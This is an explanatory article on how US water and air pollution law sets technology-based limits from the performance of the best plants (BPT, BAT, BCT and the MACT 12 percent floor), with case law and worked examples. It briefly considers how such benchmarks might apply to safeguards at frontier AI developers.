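# Best-performer and average-of-best technology standards in US pollution law, and which of them suits frontier AI safeguards

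## What does it mean to set a legal duty by what other firms achieve?

A technology-based standard is a legal limit that regulators derive from what control methods can achieve, not from how much harm the remaining pollution does. US federal law has used such standards for industrial wastewater since 1972 and for toxic air pollutants since 1990. In both programs, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studies the plants in an industry, works out how well the better ones control a given pollutant, and uses the result to set a limit for all of them. The benchmark level is the level of performance every firm must reach. It can be set at the level of the best plant, at the average of several good ones, or lower, and this choice affects both the firms' costs and the public's protection.

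Lawmakers who want to impose a similar duty on companies that build advanced AI face the same choice. US regulators have spent half a century making that choice, defending it in court and revising it.

### One mill, two ways to set its limit

Making paper from wood leaves a lot of dissolved wood in the water. In some pulping processes, more of the wood ends up in the wastewater than in the paper, according to *Weyerhaeuser Company, Petitioner, v. Douglas M. Costle* (1978), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on paper companies' challenge to EPA's limits. Bacteria that feed on this waste use up oxygen, which can suffocate the fish in a river. Regulators therefore measure the waste by its biochemical oxygen demand (BOD).

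To set a harm-based limit for a mill on a river, a regulator first decides how much oxygen the river must hold for fish to live in it. The regulator then estimates how much BOD the river can absorb at its usual flow, subtracts what the town's sewage works and the mills upstream put in, and gives the mill a share of what is left. If the fish die anyway, someone has to trace the shortage of oxygen back to a particular pipe.

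EPA bases a technology-based limit on what good mills already achieve, so it doesn't need to know anything about the river. It looks at mills that make similar products by the same process and might find that the good ones let solids settle out of the wastewater, then hold it in tanks or lagoons where bacteria consume much of the remaining pollution. It measures the pollution those mills still discharge per ton of paper and builds the limit on that number.

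Some of the mills in the 1978 case discharged into the Pacific Ocean, and their owners argued that they should not have to pay for heavy treatment because the ocean could dilute the waste. EPA's main answer was that Congress had ruled out dilution as a reason for weaker limits, and the D.C. Circuit agreed. EPA also replied that pollution had seriously injured even waters as large as the Great Lakes and Puget Sound. Its economic analysis estimated that the limits would cost $1.6 billion and close eight of 270 mills, eliminating 1,800 of 120,000 jobs. The limits would cut the mills' discharge of BOD by 5,000 tons a day.

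None of those figures measures the benefit to any particular river. A mill on a small trout stream and a similar mill on the open ocean get the same limit, so the method will sometimes require a lot of treatment for little benefit. It can also require too little, because a river with many plants on it may still be foul even when every plant meets its limit.

### Why Congress changed methods

Congress used the first method in federal water law from 1948 to 1972, then abandoned it. Standards specified how much pollution a state's interstate waters could bear, and officials were to act when a river fell short. In *Environmental Protection Agency v. California State Water Resources Control Board* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court explained why this failed. The standards addressed "the tolerable effects rather than the preventable causes" of pollution, and enforcers had to work backward from a dirty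 river to decide which discharger was responsible. Some states never developed standards. The Court also blamed the awkward division of responsibility between federal and state governments and the cumbersome enforcement procedures, so the type of standard was not the program's only problem.

Two years later, the D.C. Circuit reviewed the legislative record and found further reasons for the change. Scientists could not confidently predict how a given cut in pollution would affect a given river, and Congress thought the country had waited long enough for them to learn. Uniform national limits also removed states' temptation to relax their own rules to attract or keep factories. Finally, Congress had decided that polluters should bear the uncertainty. Before 1972 a firm could keep polluting unless someone proved damage, but afterward it had to clean up unless treatment was impractical or unachievable.

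Within a year of the vote, Resources' article *New Legislation for Water Quality* reported that some observers considered the new track questionable.

The 1972 law contains something close to a controlled comparison, because Congress let dischargers of one pollutant, heat, keep arguing that the receiving water could tolerate it. Five years later, a Senate committee reported that heat had "become an unregulated pollutant" and that the exemption had turned into a gaping loophole. Heat differs from other pollutants, and the committee was giving its judgment rather than the results of a study, but the statute, agency and years were the same for all of them.

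Toxic water pollutants went through a similar reversal. In 1972 Congress directed EPA to limit them based on their toxicity and persistence. According to *Industry Effluent Limitations Program in Disarray* (Reed, 1982), the agency at first made little progress, environmental groups began to sue in 1973, and a 1976 settlement replaced this approach with technology-based limits for 21 industries and 65 pollutants or classes of pollutants. Congress wrote the settlement's basic terms into law in 1977. The new limits were still hard to set. In 1980 the head of EPA told a House subcommittee that for many industries the agency had no technical or economic history from which to develop a standard, that it could not always measure toxics well enough to tell what a treatment removed, and that it had no long-term performance data. Limits based on what firms achieve require performance records, which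 may not exist for a new problem.

Air pollution law later followed the same course. In 1970 Congress told EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and limit each one to a level that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety." By 1990 EPA had listed eight and finished standards for seven, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). Garrett and Winner (1992), in *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions*, trace much of the delay to a dispute over what "ample margin of safety" required. EPA had not identified any risk-free level of exposure to carcinogens, so some environmental groups read the law as a demand for zero emissions, which would have driven many major industries out of business. A court rejected that reading in a case about vinyl chloride, but it also barred EPA from considering cost or feasibility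 in deciding what level was safe.

EPA then had to say how much risk was acceptable. For benzene, it proposed four possible tests. One allowed the most exposed person a risk of 1 in 10,000, and another allowed 1 in a million. To estimate that risk, EPA's modelers typically assumed that the person stayed next to the plant, day and night, for 70 years.

Here too the standard was only part of the trouble. Garrett and Winner add that many observers did not think toxic emissions were a broad problem until 1989, when the government published its first national inventory of toxic releases. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* says the data showed that US facilities emitted more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air pollutants a year. In 1990 Congress wrote a list of 189 pollutants into the statute, told EPA to regulate them industry by industry, and tied the limits to the performance of the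 best plants. It also required standards for at least 40 categories of plant within two years and for all listed categories within ten. EPA has since issued standards for well over 100 categories. The list and the deadlines surely account for part of that increase, and it is hard to say how much of the rest came from the new method of setting limits.

The law still takes harm into account. Under the Clean Water Act, as the amended 1972 statute is now called, permit writers must add stricter limits where the technology-based ones would leave a river below its water quality standard. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA must assess the residual risk within eight years of setting a technology-based standard. This is the danger that remains after every source has met the standard.

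The Supreme Court recently narrowed the first of these backstops. SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) reports a 5–4 holding that EPA may not make permit holders responsible for the quality of the water into which they discharge. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the majority reasoned that Congress had deliberately abandoned the pre-1972 approach and that a regulator must tell firms what concrete steps to take. The ruling concerned conditions on the receiving water, not limits on what leaves the pipe.

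### Which plants to compare, and what to require of them

A limit based on other firms' performance needs a rule about which firms are comparable. EPA therefore divides industry into source categories, which are groups of similar plants, and often splits these into subcategories. In a 1977 case brought by eight chemical companies, the U.S. Supreme Court described how EPA did this for makers of inorganic chemicals. EPA hired a contractor, which divided the industry into categories, recorded current pollution levels in each, and looked closely at the plants with exemplary controls. Using this work and some economic studies, the agency judged how far each level of technology required by Congress could cut pollution. It then published the contractor's study, took comments, and set precise numerical limits for 22 subcategories.

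A standard based on what other firms achieve depends heavily on which firms are grouped together. EPA sorted some 300 pulp and paper plants into 16 subcategories and 66 subdivisions. Three of the 16 use the sulfite process, which cooks wood chips in acid and creates one of the highest pollution loads of any industrial process. EPA compared sulfite mills with each other, so their limits reflect what a well-run sulfite mill can do. Most would presumably have fallen far short if compared with every other paper mill. The risk is that any firm with high emissions will argue that it belongs in a group of its own.

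Once EPA has chosen the plants to learn from, it normally requires others to match their results rather than their equipment. EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines* describes rules under which the agency picks a model technology, works out what it achieves, and requires every plant to achieve as much, without requiring any plant to install that technology. A mill may meet the limit in a cheaper way, perhaps by losing less pulp in the first place.

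This freedom depends on someone being able to measure the result. A numerical limit on wastewater is enforceable only if EPA has approved a test procedure for the pollutant. The Clean Air Act provides for cases where measurement fails. If EPA finds that an emission limit is not feasible, it may instead prescribe a design, a piece of equipment, a work practice or a way of operating. Garrett and Winner note that even then, a plant may use an alternative if it can show at least an equivalent reduction in emissions.

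### A scale of benchmark levels

Suppose a subcategory has ten mills that discharge 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 18, 22, 26, 30 and 42 pounds of BOD per ton of paper. These invented numbers illustrate how much an industry's limit depends on the choice of benchmark.

| Benchmark level | Limit (pounds of BOD per ton) | Mills that already comply |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | 16 | 5 of 10 |
| Average of the best three | 6 | 2 of 10 |
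| Best single firm | 4 | 1 of 10 |
| A level no firm has yet reached | 2, for example | 0 of 10 |

The better half of the industry already meets a median benchmark. An average of the best three mills is much stricter. The third-best mill fails it, because its result of 8 is above the limit of 6, even though that result helped to set the limit. The limit also depends on how many mills count as the best. With five in the group instead of three, it rises to 8.4 and the third mill passes.

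A standard based on the single best firm relies heavily on one set of data. If that mill uses unusual wood, or had a good year when EPA took its samples, nine other mills must still meet the resulting limit. If no firm has reached the required level, the regulator has no full-scale record and must argue from pilot plants or from treatment that works in another industry.

The three main standards in US pollution law are in the middle two rows. Under the Clean Water Act, EPA has traditionally set "best practicable control technology currently available" (BPT) at the average of the best plants, but it can base "best available technology economically achievable" (BAT) on a single plant. The Clean Air Act's "maximum achievable control technology" (MACT) has a minimum, the MACT floor, which for existing plants is generally the average of the best performing 12 percent. A standard's position can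 change, though. Where every plant in an industry performs badly, EPA may set even BPT above current practice, provided that plants can practically apply the technology. At the lenient end, the Congressional Research Service describes a standard for smaller sources of toxic air pollutants that requires only "generally available" methods and has no floor.

People often call the stricter of these standards technology-forcing. Reed explains that BAT in particular was called this because it required all companies in an industry to match the most advanced control technology in use. That forces laggards to catch up, but only the standard in the last row of the table requires a firm to do something that nobody in the industry has done.

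### Whose practice would set the level for AI?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A safeguard is a measure that keeps such a model from causing severe harm. Examples include filters that block requests for help with a biological weapon, security that stops thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and monitoring of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using computers and other tools.

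A harm-based limit for these companies would start from estimates of how likely a given model is to contribute to a catastrophe and how far each safeguard lowers that chance. EPA struggled for two decades to do something similar for airborne carcinogens, even though it had data on illness and exposure. A regulator would have much less data on catastrophes that have not happened, and may therefore be drawn to the second method, which is to tell every developer to match good practice in its industry.

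But if a law requires AI developers to match good practice, someone has to decide whose practice sets the level. It could be the practice of the median developer, the average of the few most careful, or the single most careful one. If the whole industry's safeguards are inadequate, the level might have to be one that no developer has reached. EPA could look at some 300 paper plants before it made the equivalent decision, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Moving from the second row of the table to the third may therefore mean moving from three companies' practice to one company's.

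## How do the Clean Water Act's "practicable" and "available" standards differ?

Section 301(b) of the Clean Water Act gave existing plants that discharge into US waters until July 1, 1977 to meet limits based on BPT, the "practicable" standard. They then had until 1983 to meet tighter limits based on BAT, the "available" standard. Congress postponed the second deadline twice, the second time to March 31, 1989. Section 304(b) lists what EPA must consider when it sets each kind of limit.

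Congress also created a standard for new plants, in section 306, and in 1977 added "best conventional pollutant control technology" (BCT). BCT replaced BAT for conventional pollutants, which are biochemical oxygen demand, suspended solids, acidity, fecal coliform bacteria, and oil and grease. BAT now applies to toxic pollutants and to "nonconventional" ones, which are neither toxic nor conventional.

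| Standard | Plants and pollutants | Deadline | Benchmark | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPT | Existing plants, all pollutants | 1977 | Average of the best plants | EPA compares total cost with the pollution removed |
| BAT | Existing plants, toxic and nonconventional pollutants | 1983, finally 1989 | Best plant | EPA considers cost, and the industry as a whole must be able to afford it |
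| BCT | Existing plants, conventional pollutants | 1984, finally 1989 | BPT, plus any further cut that passes a cost test | Any cut beyond BPT must be reasonably priced |
| New-plant standard | New plants, all pollutants | From the start | Best demonstrated technology | EPA considers cost but gives it less weight |

A permit needs a number, though, and none of these phrases supplies one.

### How EPA turns a technology into a number

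According to the Justice Department's brief in *PPG Industries, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, EPA learns what a model technology achieves by collecting records from plants that already use it. The agency throws out data that are unusable or reflect poor performance, then calculates a long-term average from the rest, which is the concentration these plants achieve over time.

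EPA sets limits above that average because even a well-run plant discharges more on some days than on others. It multiplies the average by a variability factor, which its statisticians find by fitting a curve to the plants' data that shows how likely each level of discharge is. The factor for a daily limit comes from the 99th percentile, the level that a plant running the technology properly would stay below 99 percent of the time. The factor for a monthly average limit comes from the 95th percentile. EPA expects firms to aim for the long-term average and treat the extra room as a margin.

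Suppose that three exemplary plants average 8, 10 and 12 milligrams per liter (mg/L) of some pollutant, and that the variability factor is 1.5. For a BPT limit, EPA averages the three plants and multiplies:

(8 + 10 + 12) ÷ 3 = 10, and 10 × 1.5 = 15 mg/L

For a BAT limit, it can start from the best plant alone:

8 × 1.5 = 12 mg/L

The plant that averages 12 has some room to spare under the BPT limit but none under the BAT limit, which it would break about half the time if its results spread evenly around its average. The plant that averages 10 would probably break the BAT limit on some days too. To get the same margin as the best plant, both would have to lower their averages to 8.

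The factor also changes the result for the ten invented paper mills described earlier. With a factor of 1.5, the limit rises from 6 pounds per ton to 9, so the third-best mill, at 8, now passes on an average day.

The variability factor can matter more than the choice of benchmark. In November 1987, EPA issued limits for about 1,000 plants that make organic chemicals, plastics and synthetic fibers, using variability factors from 1.22 to 15.7. At the top of that range, the limit is almost 16 times what the model plants achieve on average, so a plant with steady discharges could perform far worse than the model plants and still comply. The Justice Department, which was defending EPA, called the resulting limits generous.

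PPG, a chemical company, thought the limits were too tight. For 28 chemicals that evaporate easily, EPA had chosen steam stripping, which uses steam to drive the chemicals out of the water. For 12 of the 28, EPA had only 308 measurements, all from two plants, one owned by PPG and the other by Dow. For most of these 12, it averaged the two plants' results. PPG's plant exceeded the monthly limit for chloroform, and Dow's plant once exceeded the daily limit for trichloroethylene, a solvent. PPG argued that the limits were not achievable because no plant had met all of them.

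The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument. It held that EPA may choose the best plant separately for each pollutant, and that it doesn't matter if one model plant misses a limit that another meets. It also attributed Dow's one high reading to a rare accident or poor quality control. The Justice Department added that averaging had helped PPG, since Dow's plant alone would have produced a stricter chloroform limit.

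The benchmark can therefore combine several firms' best results, even if no single firm has achieved all of them. A rule for AI developers could lead to the same dispute if one company had the best misuse filters and another had the best security for its model weights.

PPG also complained that a limit set at the 99th percentile guarantees some violations. A plant that matched the model exactly would exceed its daily limit on three or four days a year. EPA's answer is the "upset" defense, which it adopted in 1979. A firm can escape liability if it proves that the excess was beyond its control and meets certain other conditions. A year earlier, the D.C. Circuit had upheld EPA's refusal to include an allowance for such episodes in the limits for paper mills. In the chemical case, the Fifth Circuit reasoned that a firm could prevent excesses caused by poor quality control and use the upset defense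 for the rest.

### How many plants count as the best?

The Act doesn't set the percentage of plants that count as "the best." EPA decides how many to include, and the courts review whether its choice was reasonable. The phrase "average of the best" comes from the legislative history, which directed EPA to look at plants "of various sizes, ages, and unit processes" in each category.

The leading example is the Fifth Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1989), which PPG wanted the Supreme Court to review. Industry challenged the 1987 rule as too strict, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged it as too lenient.

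The chemical industry had 304 plants that discharged directly into rivers and other waters. EPA chose biological treatment followed by settling as its model technology for BPT, and 99 plants used it. EPA then removed the weaker performers and based its BOD limit on the remaining 71.

NRDC asked how 71 of 99 plants could be "the best." The court replied that the 71 should be compared with all 304 plants, since EPA had already excluded 205 in its first cut. That made them about 23 percent of the industry. The Clean Air Act's standard, the best-performing 12 percent, would have given EPA about 36 plants.

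NRDC also pointed to EPA's cutoffs for the final group, 95 percent removal of BOD and a concentration of 40 mg/L. The median among the 99 plants was better, at 95.8 percent and 29 mg/L. The court answered that this median covered only the plants with biological treatment, not the whole industry. That is correct, but a plant could still count among the best with worse results than the typical plant using the same equipment. EPA's first cut also sorted plants by their equipment, not by how clean their wastewater was. The method produced a limit much stricter than the industry's worst practice, but it's a stretch to call the 71 plants an elite.

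The court allowed EPA to stop short of more advanced treatment. Sixty-four plants in the industry sent their wastewater through extra "polishing" ponds, and 17 of those met EPA's cutoffs. NRDC wanted EPA to base BPT on such ponds. EPA replied that most plants with ponds did not perform well enough, that the 17 might not be typical of so varied an industry, and that ponds need a lot of expensive land. The court accepted this reasoning and also let EPA reject an additional filtering step because its effectiveness was not well demonstrated.

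Some plants relied on waste stabilization ponds and wanted their own subcategory to avoid comparison with plants that had better treatment. The court agreed with EPA that installing a less effective technology than the model technology does not entitle a firm to a separate subcategory. The court also rejected special treatment for plants in cold regions, because the record showed that they performed about as well as plants elsewhere.

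A benchmark based on current practice can also include what earlier laws forced firms to do. In the paper mill case, the D.C. Circuit let EPA count equipment that mills had installed mainly to satisfy state pollution laws. The average of the best mills therefore partly reflected the strictest states' requirements.

### When is BPT too expensive?

For BPT, section 304(b) directs EPA to consider the total cost of a technology "in relation to the effluent reduction benefits." The D.C. Circuit called this limited balancing. EPA must compare cost with benefit. It must also consider the other listed factors, such as the age of equipment, the manufacturing process and environmental effects other than water pollution, but it decides how much weight to give them.

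The comparison favors regulation. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main Senate sponsor, said the comparison should stop EPA only where the extra reduction in pollution was "wholly out of proportion" to the cost. EPA also measures the benefit crudely, by counting pounds of pollution removed.

In the chemical industry case, the plants discharged about 161 million pounds of conventional pollutants a year. EPA estimated that its BPT limits would remove 108 million of these pounds at a cost of $76.6 million a year, after an initial investment of $215.8 million. That is 71 cents a pound, compared with the 38 cents a pound firms had been paying for their existing treatment.

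The industry's trade association argued that this was past the "knee of the curve," where the cost of removing another pound starts to climb steeply, because moving from 96 to 99 percent removal would nearly double the cost per pound. The Fifth Circuit held that the Act contains no such test. It found that 71 cents was not so high as to make EPA's decision unreasonable, and that choosing the point of diminishing returns was the agency's job.

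EPA makes this comparison for a whole category or subcategory, so a particular firm may be unable to pay. In 1977 EPA issued BPT limits for coal mines and for producers of crushed stone, sand and gravel. It offered variances (individual exceptions) to plants in unusual circumstances. An unusually high cost of compliance could count toward a variance, but a firm's inability to pay ordinary costs could not. An appeals court ordered EPA to consider ability to pay.

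In *Environmental Protection Agency v. National Crushed Stone Association* (1980), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. Justice White reasoned that a BPT limit is supposed to prohibit the practices of an industry's worst performers, which must either improve or shut down. EPA had already decided that the limit was worth its cost to the industry, and an individual owner's shortage of money didn't change that calculation.

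Before the vote, Congress had a government estimate that the first round of limits would close 200 to 300 plants. It responded by offering low-cost loans to small businesses and giving EPA the power to investigate a firm's claim that pollution rules were forcing it to cut jobs. According to White, the power to investigate was also meant to make it harder for firms to get limits relaxed by threatening to close.

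### Why BAT can cost more

The list of factors for BAT is almost the same, but Congress left out the comparison between cost and pollution removed. EPA must still consider the "cost of achieving such effluent reduction." The limit must also be economically achievable and bring "reasonable further progress" toward the Act's goal of ending the discharge of pollutants.

In *Texas Oil and Gas Association v. EPA* (1998), the Fifth Circuit described a BAT limit as what a plant would discharge if it used the best technology that EPA finds economically feasible for the category as a whole. EPA may therefore impose a limit even if its costs are far out of proportion to its benefits, as long as the industry can bear them. Under BPT, the same imbalance would be a reason not to impose the limit. According to White, BPT does not require an industry to spend as much as it can afford, and a firm that already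 has satisfactory controls may have to do nothing.

BAT's benchmark is also stricter. Courts have long read the legislative history to mean that BAT should refer at least to the best performer in an industry. The Fifth Circuit wrote in 1989 that Congress wanted these limits to rest on "the single best-performing plant in an industrial field," and it has repeated the phrase since. But the same decision upheld limits EPA had averaged from the PPG and Dow plants. EPA may rely on one plant, and as a rule it should look for the best one, but courts have not stopped it from using a small group.

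Two cases about oil and gas show how much discretion this leaves EPA. Wells bring up "produced water" along with the oil, and operators can clean and discharge it or reinject it underground. In 1993 EPA issued limits for 2,550 offshore structures, nearly all of them in the Gulf of Mexico. It limited the oil and grease in their discharges, banned the discharge of certain drilling wastes within three miles of shore, and banned the discharge of contaminated sand altogether. Oil companies objected to all three. NRDC argued that EPA should have banned the discharge of drilling wastes everywhere and required operators to reinject produced water. In *BP Exploration & Oil v. United States EPA* (1995), the Sixth Circuit upheld the rule against both challenges, mainly because Congress had left such choices to EPA.

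Four years after the offshore rule, EPA went further for coastal wells and banned all discharge of produced water and sand, except in Cook Inlet, Alaska, where it allowed some. In the 1998 case, the Fifth Circuit upheld both the ban and the exception because nothing in the Act requires identical limits for every plant in a category.

Under the same BAT text, one rule set a limit on produced water offshore and the other set a ban near the coast, and courts accepted both. A legal duty to match the "best available" technology still depends on the agency's judgment about what is available and what an industry can afford, which can move the limit a long way.

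### The limit to EPA's discretion

The courts will intervene at some point. Power plants that use steam to drive turbines discharge about 30 percent of the toxic pollutants that industries regulated under the Act release into surface waters. In 1982 EPA based its limits for these plants on surface impoundments, which are ponds where solids settle out of the wastewater. When EPA finally updated the rule in 2015, it had concluded that these ponds were "largely ineffective" against toxic pollutants, including dissolved metals such as selenium, and that better methods were affordable and already in use at some plants.

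EPA based its new BAT limits on those better methods for five of the six kinds of wastewater in the rule. It made exceptions for leachate, the liquid that seeps out of landfills and ponds full of coal ash, and for "legacy" wastewater, which plants had generated before a compliance date that permit writers would choose between late 2020 and the end of 2023. For both, EPA declared that the best available technology was the settling pond, the same technology it had used for BPT in 1982.

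In *Southwestern Electric Power Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Duncan (2019) explained why the Fifth Circuit struck down both exceptions. EPA had rejected ponds for newly generated wastewater because they would not bring reasonable further progress, but had then chosen them for older wastewater of the same kinds. No evidence in its record suggested that ponds reflected the performance of the best plant. BPT is supposed to be the starting point from which BAT makes progress, so EPA could not simply relabel the BPT standard as BAT.

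Most plants mix their old wastewater from different sources in one pond, and EPA's main defense was that it lacked data on how well better treatment would work on the mixture. The court was not persuaded, because EPA had decades of data showing that ponds worked badly and admitted that several plants were already treating mixed wastewater with chemicals, although it had no measurements from those plants. EPA had also chosen ponds where plants kept one kind of old wastewater separate, which undercut its argument about mixing.

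EPA gave different reasons for its decision on leachate, arguing that public comments on its proposal had not supplied the information it needed and that leachate made up only a very small part of power plants' pollution. Duncan noted that leachate from these plants still carried more toxic pollution, weighted by harmfulness, than the entire coal mining industry discharged. According to Justia's summary of the decision, *Southwestern Electric Power Co. v. EPA* (2019), the court concluded that the leachate limit conflated BAT with BPT in a way the Act does not permit.

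The court did not tell EPA which technology to choose, and it left open the possibility that better treatment might be too expensive for legacy wastewater. EPA had never made that argument, so the court could not uphold the rule on that ground. The rule failed largely because of EPA's own account of how badly the ponds performed. It might have been harder to challenge if EPA had studied the ponds less or been less candid about them. Gaps in the data can keep a best-performer standard low even when better practice exists, because a regulator that never measures the leading plants cannot make others match them.

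### Cheaper rules for ordinary pollution, tougher ones for new plants

Congress created BCT because it feared that BAT would force firms to spend heavily on conventional pollutants for little gain. The Sixth Circuit described the aim as preventing "technology for technology's sake." Where a firm already meets BPT, EPA may require further cuts in conventional pollutants only if the cost is reasonable. Representative Roberts, who helped write the 1977 changes, spoke of removing additional "cheap pounds" of these pollutants.

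EPA weighs the cost of the extra reduction against the amount of pollution removed, and compares the industry's cost and results with those of public sewage works. If a city can remove a pound of BOD for 50 cents and a factory would have to pay $2, the difference would count against a tighter limit for the factory, which might then only have to keep meeting BPT.

The chemical industry's trade association argued that the 1987 BPT rule had to pass the BCT cost test. The industry's plants already had permits with individual limits by 1977, so the association considered the rule a second step. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, because EPA had issued BPT limits for 13 other industries since 1977, most of whose plants had also held permits, and Congress had never repealed BPT. The rule therefore did not have to pass the BCT test, even though EPA issued it ten years after the deadline for meeting BPT.

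The benchmark therefore depends on how dangerous the pollutant is. For toxic pollutants, an existing plant must eventually match the best plant if the industry can afford it. For ordinary pollutants, it must match the average of the best plants, then cut pollution further only where that is reasonably cheap.

New plants face a separate test, which covers both conventional and toxic pollutants. Section 306 requires the greatest reduction in discharge that EPA finds achievable with the "best available demonstrated control technology," including no discharge where practicable. EPA must still consider cost, but the Fifth Circuit observed that Congress gave cost less weight for new plants. Presumably this is because a firm can design good treatment into a new plant more cheaply than it can add it to an old one.

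The Sixth Circuit treated the standard for new plants as BAT technology applied to all their pollutants, while Duncan called it even stricter than BAT. The Act's text allows EPA to go beyond BAT but does not guarantee that it will. In its 1987 chemicals rule, EPA did not consider wastewater recycling as the model for new plants. NRDC objected, and the Fifth Circuit held that the omission was arbitrary because recycling was well demonstrated and removed substantially more pollution.

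### Exceptions for individual plants

EPA's national limits bind a plant only once a federal or state official writes them into its permit. A discharge above the limit then exposes the firm to civil and criminal penalties, and both the government and private citizens can sue to enforce the civil ones. Permits last at most five years, so a new limit reaches a plant when its permit is renewed, if not before.

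The main way to avoid a national limit is to show that a plant is fundamentally different from the ones EPA studied. The D.C. Circuit accepted that BPT rules need this variance, because EPA sets limits for a group and may have overlooked something important about one member. It also approved the demanding requirement that the difference be "fundamental," which kept the variance from becoming a "yawning loophole." Since Congress changed the variance rules in 1987, according to the Fifth Circuit, a plant has had to differ in some respect other than cost. A firm must also base its request on information that it gave EPA during the rulemaking or had no reasonable chance to submit then.

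DuPont, Dow, Monsanto and other chemical companies argued that particular plants could not meet the 1987 limits, in DuPont's case because its Chambers Works plant had uniquely complex wastewater. The Fifth Circuit held that even a valid complaint about one plant did not justify striking down a national limit, and told the companies to seek variances instead. According to *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1989), ELR's summary of the court's later clarification, the court also held that it had no power to make EPA decide variance requests faster or to suspend the limits while firms waited.

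BAT has another variance that BPT lacks. Under section 301(c), a plant can get a weaker BAT limit if it shows that it will use as much technology as its owner can afford and still make reasonable further progress. The Act does not allow this variance for pollutants on its toxic list.

BAT, the stricter standard, makes allowance for a firm's finances, while BPT, the more lenient one, does not. The appeals court in the crushed stone case found this odd and reasoned that BPT had to be at least as flexible as BAT. White explained why Congress might have wanted the difference. BPT is the minimum that every plant must reach to stay in business, and a firm that asks for relief from BAT has already reached it. White wrote, "No one who can afford the best available technology can secure a variance," and a firm that does secure one must still do the most it can afford.

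## How is the Clean Air Act's 12 percent floor calculated?

Under the Clean Water Act, EPA decides how many plants count as the best, and for the chemical industry it chose 71 of 304. In 1990 Congress made that decision itself for toxic air pollutants. Section 112(d)(3) of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to average the emission limits that the best-performing 12 percent of existing plants achieve. The result is the MACT floor, the least strict limit the agency may set for those plants. Section 112(d)(2) then requires the greatest cut in emissions that EPA finds achievable, so the final limit can be stricter than the floor.

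EPA doesn't consider cost when it sets the floor, though it must for both BPT and BAT limits. Every existing plant in the group has to match the level the best plants have reached, even if some can't afford to. EPA considers cost only when it decides whether to set a standard stricter than the floor.

Although the 12 percent is fixed, EPA still has to decide which plants to group together, which data to use, what kind of average to take and how much to allow for days when plants perform worse than usual. In some rules, that allowance has affected the limit far more than the 12 percent has.

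### Listing and ranking the plants

EPA starts with a list of source categories. According to the Congressional Research Service, MACT standards cover "major sources," which emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. EPA may split a category by class, type or size of plant, and calculates a separate floor for each subcategory.

EPA next collects emissions data, ranks the plants from cleanest to dirtiest, and averages the emissions of the cleanest. Some of the data come from questionnaires that the agency sends to industry (EPA 2015). Suppose a subcategory has 40 plants, and the six cleanest emit 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 pounds of some pollutant per ton of product. Twelve percent of 40 is 4.8, which EPA would round up to five. The cleanest five average 4 pounds per ton.

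*National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants (NESHAP) Maximum Achievable Control Technology* (Cole, 2011), a contractor's memo to EPA, sets out the floors for power plants that burn coal or oil. EPA surveyed the plants' owners in 2010, collecting test results from the previous five years and ordering new tests. It sorted the generating units into seven subcategories, mostly by fuel. It discarded 14 test averages that looked like outliers on a plot, and four more from units whose highest result was over 100 times their lowest.

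EPA could use one limit to cover several listed pollutants. For coal units, it used filterable particles (those caught by a filter in the test equipment) as a proxy for toxic metals other than mercury, and hydrogen chloride as a proxy for all the acid gases. It ranked the units separately for each pollutant it measured, so the mercury and particle limits can be based on different units.

EPA also had to decide which units to count when taking 12 percent. The U.S. Code refers to existing sources "for which the Administrator has emissions information." The main coal subcategory had 1,082 units, and EPA had mercury data for 388 of them. It used 12 percent of those 388 for mercury, or 47 units, and 12 percent of all 1,082 for particles, acid gases and other metals, or 130 units. If it had used 130 units for mercury as well, a third of the units with mercury data would have counted as the best.

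If a category or subcategory has fewer than 30 plants, EPA averages the best five instead. The statute, as published on govinfo, applies this rule to plants for which EPA "has or could reasonably obtain" emissions information, so the agency has less excuse for gaps in its data on small industries.

The two rules can give a larger group a smaller pool of best performers. A group of 30 plants has a pool of four, because 12 percent of 30 is 3.6, while a group of 29 has a pool of five. In the power plant rule, EPA averaged the best five of the 11 units that burned solid fuel made from oil. Another 36 units burned low-grade coal from nearby mines, enough for the 12 percent rule to apply, but EPA had mercury data for only 11 of them. It took 12 percent of those 11, which is 1.3, and rounded up to a pool of two. A third subcategory, units that turn coal into gas before burning it, had only two members,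 and both counted as best performers. In an industry with five members or fewer, which could include frontier AI, every member would count as a best performer.

### Plants too new to the top

EPA must leave some of the cleanest plants out of the 12 percent calculation. These are plants that only recently met the lowest achievable emission rate, a separate and very strict Clean Air Act limit that applies mainly to new plants in areas with polluted air. A plant is excluded if it first met that rate within 18 months before EPA proposed the MACT standard or within 30 months before EPA issued the final one, whichever is later.

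In the invented example, suppose the plant that emits 2 pounds installed its equipment a year before EPA's proposal and reached the lowest achievable rate. EPA drops it, which leaves 39 plants. Twelve percent of 39 still rounds up to five, so the pool becomes the plants at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the average rises from 4 pounds to 5.

The exclusion keeps a very recent advance from immediately binding the whole industry. A company can also install the best equipment just before a rule comes out without tightening its own limit or its competitors'. But the floor lags behind the newest practice as a result. In the Clean Water Act's paper mill case, by contrast, the court let EPA count equipment that mills had installed mainly to satisfy state law. The text of the best-five rule doesn't exclude recent advances, so in a small category a brand-new best performer counts.

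Congress made a second concession to plants that cut emissions early. A plant that cut its toxic emissions by at least 90 percent (95 percent for toxic particles) before EPA first proposed a standard could get a permit that let it spend six years under a limit based on that cut instead of the MACT limit.

### What "average" means

In 1994, while finishing a rule for chemical plants, EPA had to decide what the statute meant by the "average emission limitation achieved by the best performing 12 percent." It had asked for comments on two readings.

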